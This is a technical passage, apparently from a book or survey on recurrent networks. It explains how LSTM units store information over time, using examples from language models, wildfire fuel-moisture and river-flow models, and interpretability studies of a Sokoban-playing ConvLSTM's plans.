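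| Group removed | Effect on all words | Effect on the last word of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Much more harm than random units (4.85 standard deviations) | Less harm than random units (0.67) |
| Integrators | Less harm than random units (2.50) | Slightly more harm than random units (0.34) |

The integrators fit the idea that long memory matters most at the end of a sentence, where the network has the most context to use, though the effect there is small. For the average word, removing these long-span units harmed prediction less than removing random ones, so how long a unit stores information is evidently a different property from how much it matters for prediction.

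The link between span and connections may exist only in some networks. It appeared in the character-level LSTM, with a correlation of 0.24, but not in a GRU or in an LSTM with only 100 units per layer. Both of those networks had a similarly small share of long-span units. The GRU also predicted text much worse than the main network, so the comparison between them is uneven.

### Choosing the spans in advance

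Mahto and colleagues set the units' memory spans themselves and observed what changed. They started from a mismatch between language and single units. The statistical connection between two words in a text weakens roughly as a power of the distance t between them, t^(−d), whereas a unit with a constant forget gate loses its contents exponentially, which is eventually far faster. If d is 0.56, for example, (t + 1)^(−d) falls to 26% after 10 steps and to 7.5% after 100. An exponential that also reaches 26% after 10 steps falls to about a millionth after 100.

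Many exponentials with different time constants can add up to a power law. Mahto and colleagues worked out the mixture needed, which is known as an inverse gamma distribution:

P(T) = T^(−d−1) × e^(−1/T) / Γ(d)

Here P(T) is the relative frequency of units with time constant T, and Γ(d) is a constant that makes the frequencies sum to 1. Most units in this mixture have short spans, and a few have very long ones. The estimated spans of an LSTM trained on newspaper text roughly followed such a distribution. When the same design was trained on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before, the spans clustered around half a step.

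They then built a network with a chosen span for each unit in the first two of its three layers. If the inputs to a forget gate average out, its typical value is the sigmoid of its constant b, usually called its bias. A time constant T therefore requires

b = −ln(e^(1/T) − 1)

For a timescale T of 100, the forget gate's bias b is 4.6 and its typical value is 0.99. The input gate received the opposite bias, −b, so units that keep more of their old contents also add less new input. These biases were fixed during training, but the gates still responded to the text through their other weights. First-layer units had a T of 3 or 4. In the second layer, 80% of the units had a T below 20, and the rest had values ranging into the thousands.

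The next table gives the perplexity of this network and of a standard one. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word, and a perplexity of 60 is equivalent to choosing among 60 equally likely words.

| Occurrences of the word in training | Newspaper text, standard | Newspaper text, chosen spans | Wikipedia, standard | Wikipedia, chosen spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 | 7.49 | 7.46 |
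| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 | 49.70 | 48.52 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 | 320.59 | 308.43 |
| Under 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 | 4,631.08 | 4,318.72 |
| All words | 61.40 | 59.69 | 69.88 | 68.08 |

Perplexity fell by about 7% for the rarest words and hardly changed for the most common. Nearby words are usually enough to predict a word such as "the", while predicting a rare name or technical term depends more on the subject of the passage. Ablation supports this explanation. When the researchers set the outputs of 50 second-layer units at a time to zero, removing units with time constants of 20 to 300 worsened predictions of rare words most, and removing units with time constants below 1 worsened predictions of the most frequent words most.

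These units therefore differ in how far back the useful information they hold lies. A unit's span doesn't identify that information, since two units with a T of 100 could hold entirely different things.

Choosing how long units hold their contents also helped with nested brackets of two kinds. A 256-unit LSTM with chosen spans got every prediction right on 93.8% of the strings, compared with 91.7% for a standard one. Both did far better than the four-unit LSTMs of Suzgun and colleagues, but they still often failed on strings with matching brackets more than 75 symbols apart.

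### Gates as clocks

Mahto and colleagues took their method of setting spans from *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018). That paper derives gates from the requirement that if a network can process a signal, a network of the same kind should also be able to process it slowed down. A simple recurrent network fails this requirement because it replaces its whole state at every step.

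Suppose the signal now takes ten steps to do what it used to do in one. To behave as before, the network should move only about a tenth of the way towards its new state at each step:

hₜ = α × (new state) + (1 − α) × hₜ₋₁, with α = 0.1

If the signal's speed varies, α must vary too, so the network has to compute it from the input as a learned gate g. The gate g acts as the input gate, and 1 − g acts as the forget gate. One can think of g as the amount of the network's own time that passes during a step. At g = 0.01 very little of that time passes, and the network holds its contents for about 1/g, or 100, steps. This agrees with the time constant of 99.5 for a forget gate of 0.99.

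Tallec and Ollivier tested this on a very easy task, recalling the previous character of a random sequence, and made it hard only by repeating characters. Simple networks did much worse once the repetition was more than slight. Networks with a constant α for each unit performed perfectly when every character was repeated the same number of times, but not when the number of repetitions varied. Networks with learned gates performed perfectly in both cases.

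The same reasoning suggests spreading the starting values of an LSTM's biases so that the units' spans cover the distances expected in the data. In a task that required adding two numbers from a sequence of 750, this made learning seven times faster. On ordinary text it made almost no difference (1.37 bits per character instead of 1.38), presumably because most characters depend on the few before them.

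The clock derivation accounts for only part of an LSTM. It ties the input and forget gates together, so a unit that keeps everything writes nothing, but an LSTM unit that counts has both gates near 1. Like a GRU, it has no output gate. It also covers only signals that slow down. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook treatment of the same derivation, explains that a signal sped up too far changes between one step and the next, so the network never receives the missing part.

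### Changing the clock of a trained network

*Geometric Deep Learning* also notes that a gated network trained at one speed could handle another constant speed if its gates were rescaled and its other parameters left unchanged. Hirschi developed such a method for wildfire fuel moisture in 2026. Foresters class dead wood by how quickly it responds to the weather. A 10-hour stick makes 63% of its adjustment to new conditions in 10 hours, while a 100-hour log takes 100 hours to adjust by the same proportion. Sensors provide plenty of data for 10-hour fuels but very little for the other classes.

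In the simplest model of drying, a fuel's moisture each hour is a fraction a of its previous value plus a fraction 1 − a of a value set by the weather. An LSTM unit with f = a and i = 1 − a follows the same update rule. For 10-hour fuel, a is 0.905 and the forget gate's bias is 2.25. For 100-hour fuel, a is 0.990 and the bias is 4.60. Adding 2.35 to the forget gate's bias and subtracting 2.35 from the input gate's therefore turns the 10-hour model into the 100-hour model. Hirschi proves that an LSTM unit can approximate any such system, and any change in its speed, as closely as desired. The proof omits both tanh functions and holds the output gate near 1, so the unit emits almost exactly the value it stores.

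A trained network doesn't meet these conditions, so Hirschi searched for the shifts that worked best. The method added one number to all the forget-gate biases in the network's layer of 64 LSTM units and another to all the input-gate biases. This changed 128 of 21,825 parameters but fitted only two numbers to the new data. For 1-hour, 100-hour and 1,000-hour fuels, the predictions were about as accurate as those of established methods that retrain far more of the network.

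The data came from one site in Oklahoma, with 206 to 271 test observations for each of these classes, so the method may do better or worse elsewhere. Moisture also suits the method unusually well, because theory supplies both the quantity to store and the rate at which it should fade. No such rates are known for a language model's units, and adding the same constant to all their biases would lengthen the memory of a number unit and a topic unit alike.

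## Snow and soil moisture in the cells of river-flow models

As with fuel moisture, we know from physics roughly what a network should store to predict a river's flow. Snow that falls in January may reach the river in May, and the effect of a rainstorm depends on how wet the soil already is. Hydrologists usually model a river basin, the area that drains to one point on a river, as a set of stores that fill and empty by fixed rules. An LSTM, which is given no such rules, reads a year of daily weather and learns to output the river's flow on the last day. Its training targets never include snow or soil water. Researchers can then compare its cell states with separate estimates of both.

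An LSTM unit can imitate a snow store much as it imitates drying wood. Snowfall enters the cell state through i × g. Because the gates take the day's temperature as an input, the forget gate can stay near 1 in winter and drop in spring.

### Ten cells and one winter

Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, examined two networks with ten units each, trained on different American river basins. In the Clearwater River basin, 56% of the precipitation falls in freezing temperatures, while none does in the Little River basin. The inputs were precipitation, solar radiation, vapour pressure, and minimum and maximum temperature. A linear layer calculated the flow from the hidden states on the last day. On data from later years, the networks scored 0.76 and 0.72 for Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average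 flow.

Kratzert and colleagues compared each cell state with the water held in snow, in the upper soil and in the ground below. They had no measurements of these stores, so they used values calculated by an established hydrological model. In both basins, several cell states correlated strongly with both soil stores, and in the snowy basin some also correlated with the snow. The published plot shows only correlations above 0.5, and the text gives no exact values, so we know only roughly how close the match was. The correlations with groundwater were higher in the Little River basin, where groundwater supplies a smaller share of the flow. This doesn't fit the physical reading well, and the researchers could not explain it.

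They then examined cell 4 of the Clearwater network, which had the highest correlation with snow. Its cell state began to rise in October 1999, as the temperature dropped to around freezing. They used integrated gradients to find out which inputs caused this. The method moves the inputs in small steps from zero to their actual values and adds up each input's effect. Precipitation raised the cell state and solar radiation lowered it, but only when the temperature was near or below freezing. The cell emptied as the weather warmed, especially once the daily minimum rose above freezing. Flow in this river typically stays low through the winter, despite heavy precipitation, and peaks in spring or early summer.

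A full snow cell must therefore leave the predicted flow almost unchanged in January but raise it when the snow melts. The output gate could do this by opening on warm days. Suppose the cell state is 1.2. With the output gate at 0.05 in January, the unit emits 0.04, and with the gate at 0.8 in late April, it emits 0.67. By June the cell state has fallen to 0.1, and the unit emits only 0.08 with the gate still at 0.8. Kratzert and colleagues plotted the cell state but not the output gate or the hidden state, so we can't tell whether the network works this way. The unit could also emit a strong signal all winter while other units cancel its effect on the prediction.

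Integrated gradients also showed how many days of past weather affected the predicted flow. In the Clearwater basin, the span was under 10 to 20 days in summer. It lengthened through the winter and levelled off at 140 to 150 days around 10 April, when the main melt began. Kratzert and colleagues conclude that the network uses the whole winter's weather during the melt. This is about right for April, when 145 days reach back to mid-November, but by early June the same span goes back only to mid-January. The network for the snow-free basin also used about 120 days of weather late in the wet season, so a long memory alone isn't a sign of snow.

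*Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) used river flow simulated by a hydrological model called SWAT and compared the LSTM's internal features with SWAT's own snowpack and soil water. These reference values were therefore closer to the process that the network had to learn. The researchers selected the features with the highest correlations but still described the agreement as "not very high". They thought that an LSTM might need much more training data to model these stores accurately without being given their values.

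### Probes across Great Britain

A network may also spread information about one store over many units. In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) therefore trained linear probes on all the cell states together. Their LSTM had 64 units and covered 669 British basins. It received daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited. It also received 21 fixed facts about each basin, such as soil texture and land cover.

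The reference values came from ERA5-Land, a global dataset with soil moisture and snow calculated from a reconstruction of past weather. Lees and colleagues fitted one probe for each of four soil layers, using the same weights for every catchment. From the top layer down, the median correlations across catchments were 0.85, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.77. These scores are from the training period, but a probe with 64 weights can hardly overfit years of daily data from 669 catchments.

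For snow depth, the median correlation was 0.84 across the 33 catchments where more than 5% of the precipitation falls as snow. The share of variance the probe accounts for is the square of the correlation, or about 71%, not the 84% that Lees and colleagues give. When they fitted a snow probe to all 669 catchments, its weights shrank to zero because few of them have much snow.

The soil probes tracked changes in moisture but not its absolute level. In a catchment drier than the British average, the probe's output still varied around that average. Adding a constant for each catchment corrected this, as did using a small non-linear probe. The non-linear result is harder to interpret because the cell states may reflect a catchment's fixed characteristics. A flexible probe could use these to identify the catchment and output its usual moisture, much as a probe for grammar can memorise words.

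Lees and colleagues report no probes on hidden states, so their results don't show whether c carries more information about soil water than h does. They chose the cell state because it corresponds to the stores in a hydrological model. Probes on the two did about equally well for grammatical number, but soil moisture may give a different result. Soil moisture varies continuously, so a unit probably has to represent it by the size of its cell state, which a varying output gate obscures more than the sign. A probe could partly compensate by combining many units. The reference data already exist, so it would be easy to compare probes on c and h.

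### Season and weather as rival explanations

Snow and soil moisture follow the seasons, as does almost anything calculated from the weather. If a snowpack followed the upper half of a sine wave during the winter half of the year and was zero for the rest, its correlation with a yearly sine wave in step with it would be 0.92, although the sine wave contains no information about how much snow fell. The correlations from single years in the Clearwater basin are therefore weak evidence of a snow store. The response of cell 4 to precipitation near freezing is better evidence, because a simple calendar signal would not depend on precipitation.

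Lees and colleagues ran two controls on their soil probes. In one, they paired each catchment's soil moisture with the cell states from another catchment. In the other, they shifted the cell states by 180 days. They fitted new probes each time. The table gives the resulting correlations and the scores the paper reports beside them for correctly matched data. Those matched scores differ slightly from the paper's main results.

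| Soil layer | Matched data | Another catchment's cell states | Cell states shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 7 to 28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28 to 100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100 to 289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The half-year shift is a strong test of the seasonal explanation. It turns a smooth yearly cycle upside down, and a newly fitted probe could compensate by reversing the signs of its weights. If the cell states and the soil moisture shared only such a cycle, the scores would barely have dropped. They dropped a great deal in the upper two layers, so season can't be the whole explanation there. It may explain more of the match in the deeper layers, where the scores dropped less.

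The scores stayed high with another catchment's cell states, probably because much of Britain gets wet and dries out at the same time. For the second layer, the squared correlations show that matched cell states explain 81% of the variance and another catchment's explain 58%. Most of the match therefore doesn't depend on conditions in the particular catchment. The rest does, but it could come from local weather, which neither control separates from soil water.

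Soil moisture is roughly the rain that has fallen minus the water that has drained away or evaporated, so it depends largely on past weather. ERA5-Land's soil moisture and the LSTM's cell states both come from weather data, so a probe could succeed simply because the cells hold running averages of rain and temperature. An LSTM may hold such averages to some extent even before training. For example, the river-flow networks in Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025), *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, start with a forget-gate bias of 3, which gives a typical forget gate of 0.95 and a time constant of about 21 days.

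To show how much training contributes, researchers could also fit the same probes to running averages of the weather and to the cell states of an untrained LSTM. If the probes scored nearly as well on either as on the trained network, their high scores would not be evidence that the network had learned about soil water. Lees and colleagues report neither control.

The probes had a median correlation of 0.64 with satellite estimates of moisture near the surface, which come from microwave measurements and not from a weather record. This is lower than their correlation with ERA5-Land, but the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land have a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so neither can serve as an exact standard. The satellite result makes it less likely that the probes merely reproduced the way ERA5-Land calculates moisture from weather. It doesn't rule out that they recovered running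 averages of the weather, because real soil also gets wetter when it rains.

The probes support the claim that the network's cell states contain information from which snow and soil moisture can be estimated. Lees and colleagues go further and conclude that the network gets the right results for physically plausible reasons. Showing that the network uses this information would require an intervention. For example, a researcher could empty cell 4 in the Clearwater network at the start of April and check whether the predicted flow falls in May. Emptying it in August, when there is no snow to melt, should change very little.

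### The ceiling on predicted flow

Even if the cell states represent stored water perfectly, the way the network turns them into a prediction limits how large a flood it can predict. The final layer multiplies each hidden state hⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds a constant b:

predicted flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Every hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so no term can exceed the absolute value of its weight. Therefore

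predicted flow < b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) derive this ceiling in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*. It is fixed once training ends, regardless of the weather inputs.

Suppose a network has three units with weights of 20, −15 and 10 and a constant of 5, so it can't predict more than 50. With the output gates fully open and cell states of 3, −3 and 3, it predicts 49.8. Doubling all three cell states raises the prediction by only 0.2. The same flattening hides large counts in networks that process brackets. In a river-flow model, it can make the predictions for a catastrophic flood and an ordinary one nearly the same.

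The ceiling depends on the floods in the training data, because the final layer needs large weights to predict large flows. In 2024, Kratzert and colleagues compared one LSTM trained on 531 American basins with 531 LSTMs trained on one basin each. In the test years, 10 daily flows exceeded the ceiling of the shared network, while more than 6,000 exceeded the ceilings of the single-basin networks. They therefore recommend training on many basins rather than one. The 2019 snow cell came from a single-basin network.

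Baste and colleagues tested how LSTMs respond to extreme rain. They trained five networks of 64 units on 196 Swiss catchments, with snow among the inputs, so this study can't show whether an LSTM learns to represent snow without being given snow data. The networks did well on ordinary test data, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.84. But the highest flow they could predict averaged only 73 mm per day, equivalent to a layer of water 73 mm deep draining from the whole catchment. The training data included 66 daily flows above that limit, the largest of which was 183 mm during a flood in August 2005.

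The researchers then replaced the observed rain on 201 very wet dates with the amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The highest flow the networks predicted was 60 mm, after 304 mm of rain in one day. Even 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days didn't raise it further. In the three catchments with the strongest response, one-day rainfall expected once in 300 years was on average 39% more than that expected once in 50 years, but predicted flow was only 6% higher. Hydrologists generally expect the share of rain that reaches the river to stay the same or rise as the ground becomes saturated.

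### Full cells and rain that never enters

The flattening of tanh explains only part of this. Baste and colleagues counted a unit as saturated if the absolute value of tanh(c) was at least 0.9, which requires a cell state of about 1.47 or more in either direction. In one-day storms, many units stayed unsaturated, and more rain hardly changed the number of saturated ones. The researchers report that the input gates kept out most of the extreme rain or the forget gates discarded most of the earlier contents, but they don't publish the gate values.

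The update rule also limits how much a cell state can rise in one day. The input gate and the candidate together add less than 1, whether 300 mm or 1,000 mm of rain falls. A cell state that starts at 0 therefore can't reach 1.47 in a day, but it can in two or three. This fits the results for longer storms. At Andermatt, the most saturated of the five networks had 34 saturated units in the 300-year one-day storm and 45 in the three-day storm.

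The network can therefore lose information about a flood in two places. In a long storm, a cell state may keep growing while the hidden state barely changes, so a probe on the cell state could recover information that is no longer clear in the hidden state. In a one-day storm, much of the information about the extra rain never enters the cell state, so a probe there could not recover it.

### Attempts to raise the limit

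Baste and colleagues tried larger networks and more training data. The table gives flows in mm per day.

| Units | Training data | Largest flow in training | Ceiling | Highest predicted flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Swiss | 183 | 73 | 60 |
| 256 | Swiss | 183 | 120 | 76 |
| 64 | Swiss and American | 299 | 115 | 84 |
| 256 | Swiss and American | 299 | 193 | 110 |

Both changes helped, but even the best network's predictions stayed far below the largest flow in its training data. Penalising the largest error more heavily raised the ceiling above 100 mm, but the highest predicted flow for the three most responsive catchments rose only from 60 to 63 mm. Overall accuracy also fell. The researchers suspect that training does little to make the network fit such floods, because flows above the original ceiling made up about 0.01% of the data.

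Changing the unit didn't solve the problem. Replacing the output tanh with softplus, a function with no upper limit, made training unstable. The sLSTM, whose exponential gates might have let more of the rain through, had a lower ceiling of 66 mm, and its highest predicted flow was 52 mm. It still has a ceiling because it emits o × c / n, where c / n is a weighted average of candidates between −1 and 1. The hidden state therefore stays between −1 and 1, and the same derivation applies.

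A hybrid model avoids the ceiling by calculating the flow outside the LSTM. In the version Baste and colleagues tested, the LSTM sets the parameters of a conventional hydrological model each day, and that model calculates how water is stored and released to the river. Its predictions rose roughly in proportion to the rain and reached 144 mm per day. On ordinary test data, the hybrid was slightly less accurate than the LSTM, with a median efficiency of 0.79. Because the storms were artificial, there are no measured floods to check the predictions against, so the experiment shows only that the hybrid's response is more plausible.

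The difference seems smaller on real extreme floods. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, found that hybrids performed about as well as an LSTM in most cases and had slightly lower errors in the most extreme ones. Baste and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Frame and colleagues, who excluded high flows from the training data. For the most extreme events, their LSTM did better than one of two conventional models and only slightly worse than the other.

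## A game-playing network whose plans lie in the hidden state

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. It therefore helps to plan a route for each box before moving. A network that does this has to store the routes while it carries them out. In the Sokoban network that researchers have analyzed most thoroughly, an LSTM, the hidden state carries most of the plan from one move to the next, although one would expect to find it in the cell state.

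### An LSTM laid out as a map

Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the design, called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, so it learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a search program for trying out moves.

In a ConvLSTM, each channel has one unit for every square of the board, and all the units in a channel share the same weights. A unit's gates receive the hidden states of its own square and the eight squares around it, plus a summary of the whole board. The version called DRC(3,3) has three layers of 32 channels each, which makes 96 channels in total and 9,600 units on a 10-by-10 board. It runs all three layers three times before every move, and each run is called a "tick". After the third tick, a small conventional network reads the last layer's hidden states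 and chooses the move.

DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the standard test levels, while a network of ordinary LSTM layers, stacked and repeated in the same way, solved 74%. On harder levels, DRC networks solved about 5% more when Guez and colleagues made them stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggests that the network uses the extra time to improve a plan, but it doesn't show where the plan is.

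Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released a DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million parameters. Its output gate uses tanh instead of the usual sigmoid, so the gate ranges from −1 to 1 and is shut at 0. The rule h = o × tanh(c) still holds, but h can now have the opposite sign from c. With a cell state of 0.8, the unit emits 0.63 when the gate is 0.95 and −0.63 when it is −0.95.

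*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a channel that marks squares from which the agent will move down. At such a square, the incoming weights push both the candidate and the output gate below zero. The unit therefore writes negative content, and the negative output gate makes the emitted value positive.

### Reading and editing plans in the cell state

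Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC(3,3) agent on 8 by 8 boards and probed its cell states after the last tick of each move. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each could also predict "never". Each probe received only the 32 cell states of one layer at that square.

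"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and produces few false positives. The table gives the range of scores across the four directions.

| Values read at the square | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
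| Cell state, layer 1 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| Cell state, layer 2 | 0.82 to 0.83 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Cell state, layer 3 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| What stands on the square | 0 to 0.23 | 0 to 0.31 |

A probe can predict little about the future from the contents of one square, so the last row is an easy baseline to beat. Giving the probes the surrounding eight squares as well raised the baseline score to at most 0.42. The scores on cell states also rose during training, so the network's design alone doesn't explain them. The river-flow studies did not include such a comparison.

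The plan seems to be a map of moves rather than a list. Bush and colleagues trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the board, despite having 64 times as many parameters.

To test whether the agent uses the map, they built levels with a short and a long route, either for the agent or for a box. The agent normally chooses the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the cell states along the short route, and the probe's weights for the appropriate direction to the cell states at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, with those for edits of similar size made with untrained, random probes.

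| Route changed | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | Trained | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

This experiment includes a random edit of the same size and an edit towards the worse choice, two checks that the correction of grammatical number lacked. It is good evidence that the agent acts on what the probes read. The researchers made the 200 levels of each type by reflecting and rotating only 25 designs, so the rates may not hold for ordinary levels.

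The edits don't show that the cell state carries the plan from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" edits at every step, so no edit had to persist from an earlier step. Changing c also changes the h that the unit then emits, and they did not probe or edit h separately.

Finding a plan with probes seems to be easier than showing how the network uses it, at least for AI agents. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave groups of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, but withheld the published results. The groups recovered 8.33 of 11 findings on average. They did best on the probing results but did not discover that the network plans both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

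### Single channels that mark planned moves

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the hidden states of all 96 channels in the network released the year before and found that they could read much of its plan without a probe. In many channels, a strong value at a square means that a box there will move in one particular direction, such as down. They found 20 channels for box moves, 10 for the agent's moves and 29 that combine several directions, and called these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, 8 mark objects such as targets, 8 represent the next move, and 21 have no clear meaning.

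The labels fit only roughly. A linear model given the board and the actual future moves predicted the channels with an average correlation of 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the agent channels. With the board alone, the correlations were 0.21 and 0.13. The channels therefore reflect future moves, but much of their variation remains unexplained. Some of it may come from routes that the network evaluated but did not take.

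The researchers tested which channels depended on information from earlier steps by setting a channel's earlier hidden state to zero and recomputing the channel from the previous observation only. This kept whatever one step of processing could supply and removed anything older. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the 37 others lowered it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels accounts for only part of the difference, since doing it to a random 37 of them still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

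They also edited channels to change the agent's next action. The table below compares the success rates with those of the 2024 probes, which read c and h together.

| Values edited | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7 |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent channels together | 88.1 |
| Box channels | 86.3 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 |
| 2024 probe for box moves | 82.5 |
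| 2024 probe for agent moves | 20.7 |

The first two rows are unsurprising, because those channels lie directly before the choice of action. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The results for the agent's moves support this. For box moves, the difference is under four points and the margin of error on each figure is above two points, so direct reading was simpler but not clearly better. The 2024 scores are also best-case figures, because they count an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked without leaving a box obviously stuck. For box moves, the average over all alternatives was only 49.3%.

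### Replacing each value by its average

These edits show that the hidden state contains a usable plan, but the cell state could still be what preserves it. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing one kind of value at a time with its average, in all three layers and at the first tick of every step.

| Value replaced by its average | Fall in solve rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Forget gate f | 2.66 |
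| Cell state c carried over from the previous step | 21.28 |
| Input gate i | 100 |
| Candidate g | 100 |
| Output gate o | 100 |
| Hidden state h | 100 |

A fall of 100% means the network solved no levels, so the percentages are shares of its normal solve rate. In 2024, the network solved 76.6% of medium-difficulty levels. Starting from that rate, it would still solve about 60% of those levels with an averaged cell state and about 75% with an averaged forget gate.

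With both averages in place, the update rule becomes

cₜ ≈ μ + i × g

where μ is a constant, the average forget gate times the average old cell state. The unit then keeps no record of its own past in c. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the cell state to preserve that record, but here the network can do without it on most of the levels it solves.

The replacement affected only the first of three ticks. It removed what the cell state carries from one move to the next, but during the second and third ticks the cell state could still pass on what the unit had just written. The result is therefore about memory between moves, and the network may depend much more on its cell states within a move.

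The total failures are harder to interpret. Averaging the input gate, the candidate or the output gate disrupts the processing of the current board as well as any memory, so those three results are weak evidence about storage. The hidden state matters more, because it is the only other route for the layers to pass information to the next move. Even here, a fall of 100% probably reflects some general disruption, since with all the path channels cut off from their past, the network still solved more than two fifths of the levels it normally solves.

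Medium levels are also a hard test of memory. Guez and colleagues selected them by training a smaller DRC network, clearing its memory at every step, and keeping only the levels it could not solve in ten attempts. That network still solved around 95% of the easier levels. A Sokoban player mostly needs memory to avoid working out the same plan again, since the whole board is always in view.

### How memory can travel through h

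A plan can survive without a lasting cell state because every gate and the candidate receive the previous hidden states. Suppose a unit's forget gate is at 0, its input and output gates are at 0.9, and a weight of 3 connects its own hidden state to its candidate. If it emitted 0.63 at the last tick, the next values are

g = tanh(3 × 0.63) = 0.955

c = 0.9 × 0.955 = 0.86

h = 0.9 × tanh(0.86) = 0.63

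The unit emits 0.63 again and can keep doing so indefinitely. Its cell state stays at 0.86, and the unit writes that value anew at every tick.

Clearing c between two ticks would change nothing, because the forget gate would remove it at the next tick. Setting h to zero once would erase the memory permanently, because the next candidate would be tanh(0) = 0. For unit A in the first worked example, clearing h would change nothing, while clearing c would erase the memory.

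Such a loop explains how the cell state can contain the plan without being needed to preserve it. The network rewrites c from the hidden states at each tick, so a probe on c can succeed even if nothing in c lasts. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that c and h look very similar in their network. Editing c also works, because the unit emits the change and the loop carries it forward. This may be what happened in Bush and colleagues' experiments, though they studied a different network and nobody has reported the averaging test on it.

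In the Sokoban network, many of these weights connect neighbouring squares, so they extend a plan as well as maintain it. A "down" mark on one square helps produce another on the square below, and separate weights build the route backwards from the target. Taufeeque and colleagues found that planned routes fade after 10 to 15 squares on large boards, and that the network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, the network solved such levels up to 25 by 25.

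The single-unit loop shows why a small increase can matter so much. With a weight of 1.1 instead of 3, the emitted value shrinks at every tick and approaches zero. If that weight is multiplied by 1.2, to 1.32, the value settles at about 0.26.

The tanh output gate also helps remove bad routes. At a wall, the gate can turn strongly negative, so the unit emits a negative value. The same weights that extend a route then spread this negative value back along the route and erase it, which leaves room for another. To block this, the researchers made the negative values positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. In a larger test, this change kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that mark distant moves, and in 48.9% for channels that mark moves within about ten steps.

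### A later move waits in another channel

A unit whose memory depends on h has to keep emitting its content to retain it, so it can't store a move behind a closed output gate until the move is due.

Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first will go right and the second will later go down. If both moves were active in the short-term channels, they would compete, because the strongest direction at a square suppresses the others. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network puts the later move in a separate long-term channel, which takes no part in this competition.

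From the beginning, the long-term "down" channel acts on the output gate of a short-term "down" channel, but the short-term "right" channel keeps the short-term "down" channel's input gate nearly shut. Once the first box has moved right, its mark disappears, the input gate opens, and the short-term "down" channel becomes active.

The next table illustrates this with made-up values for the short-term "down" unit, leaving out any old content in its cell state.

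| Moment | i | g | c | o | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the push to the right | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| After it | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.54 |

The output gate is open throughout, and the input gate controls when the move appears, whereas in the number units the output gate controls the timing. The content stays in another channel until it is needed, and only then enters the unit.

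### Where the forget gate still matters

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the forget gates are important for one job, picking out the next action from the complete plan. Four channels do this, one for each direction. At the first tick, another channel marks the agent's square, which raises the forget gates of all four channels there. The agent's planned moves in one direction lower the forget gates of the channels for the other three. The channel for the correct direction can therefore accumulate a value in its cell state at the agent's square, and by the second tick it is strongly active.

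Four more channels then copy the strongest value in each of these across the whole board, and the final network reads the action from them. This is ordinary LSTM storage, but it lasts for ticks, not moves. The 2.66% figure probably understates the forget gate's importance, because the test averaged the gate only at the first tick and the accumulation continues after it.

The published analysis contains no such explanation for the cell state's 21.28%. Something that c carries between moves helps with about a fifth of the levels the network normally solves.

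### One network in depth, four by automatic labels

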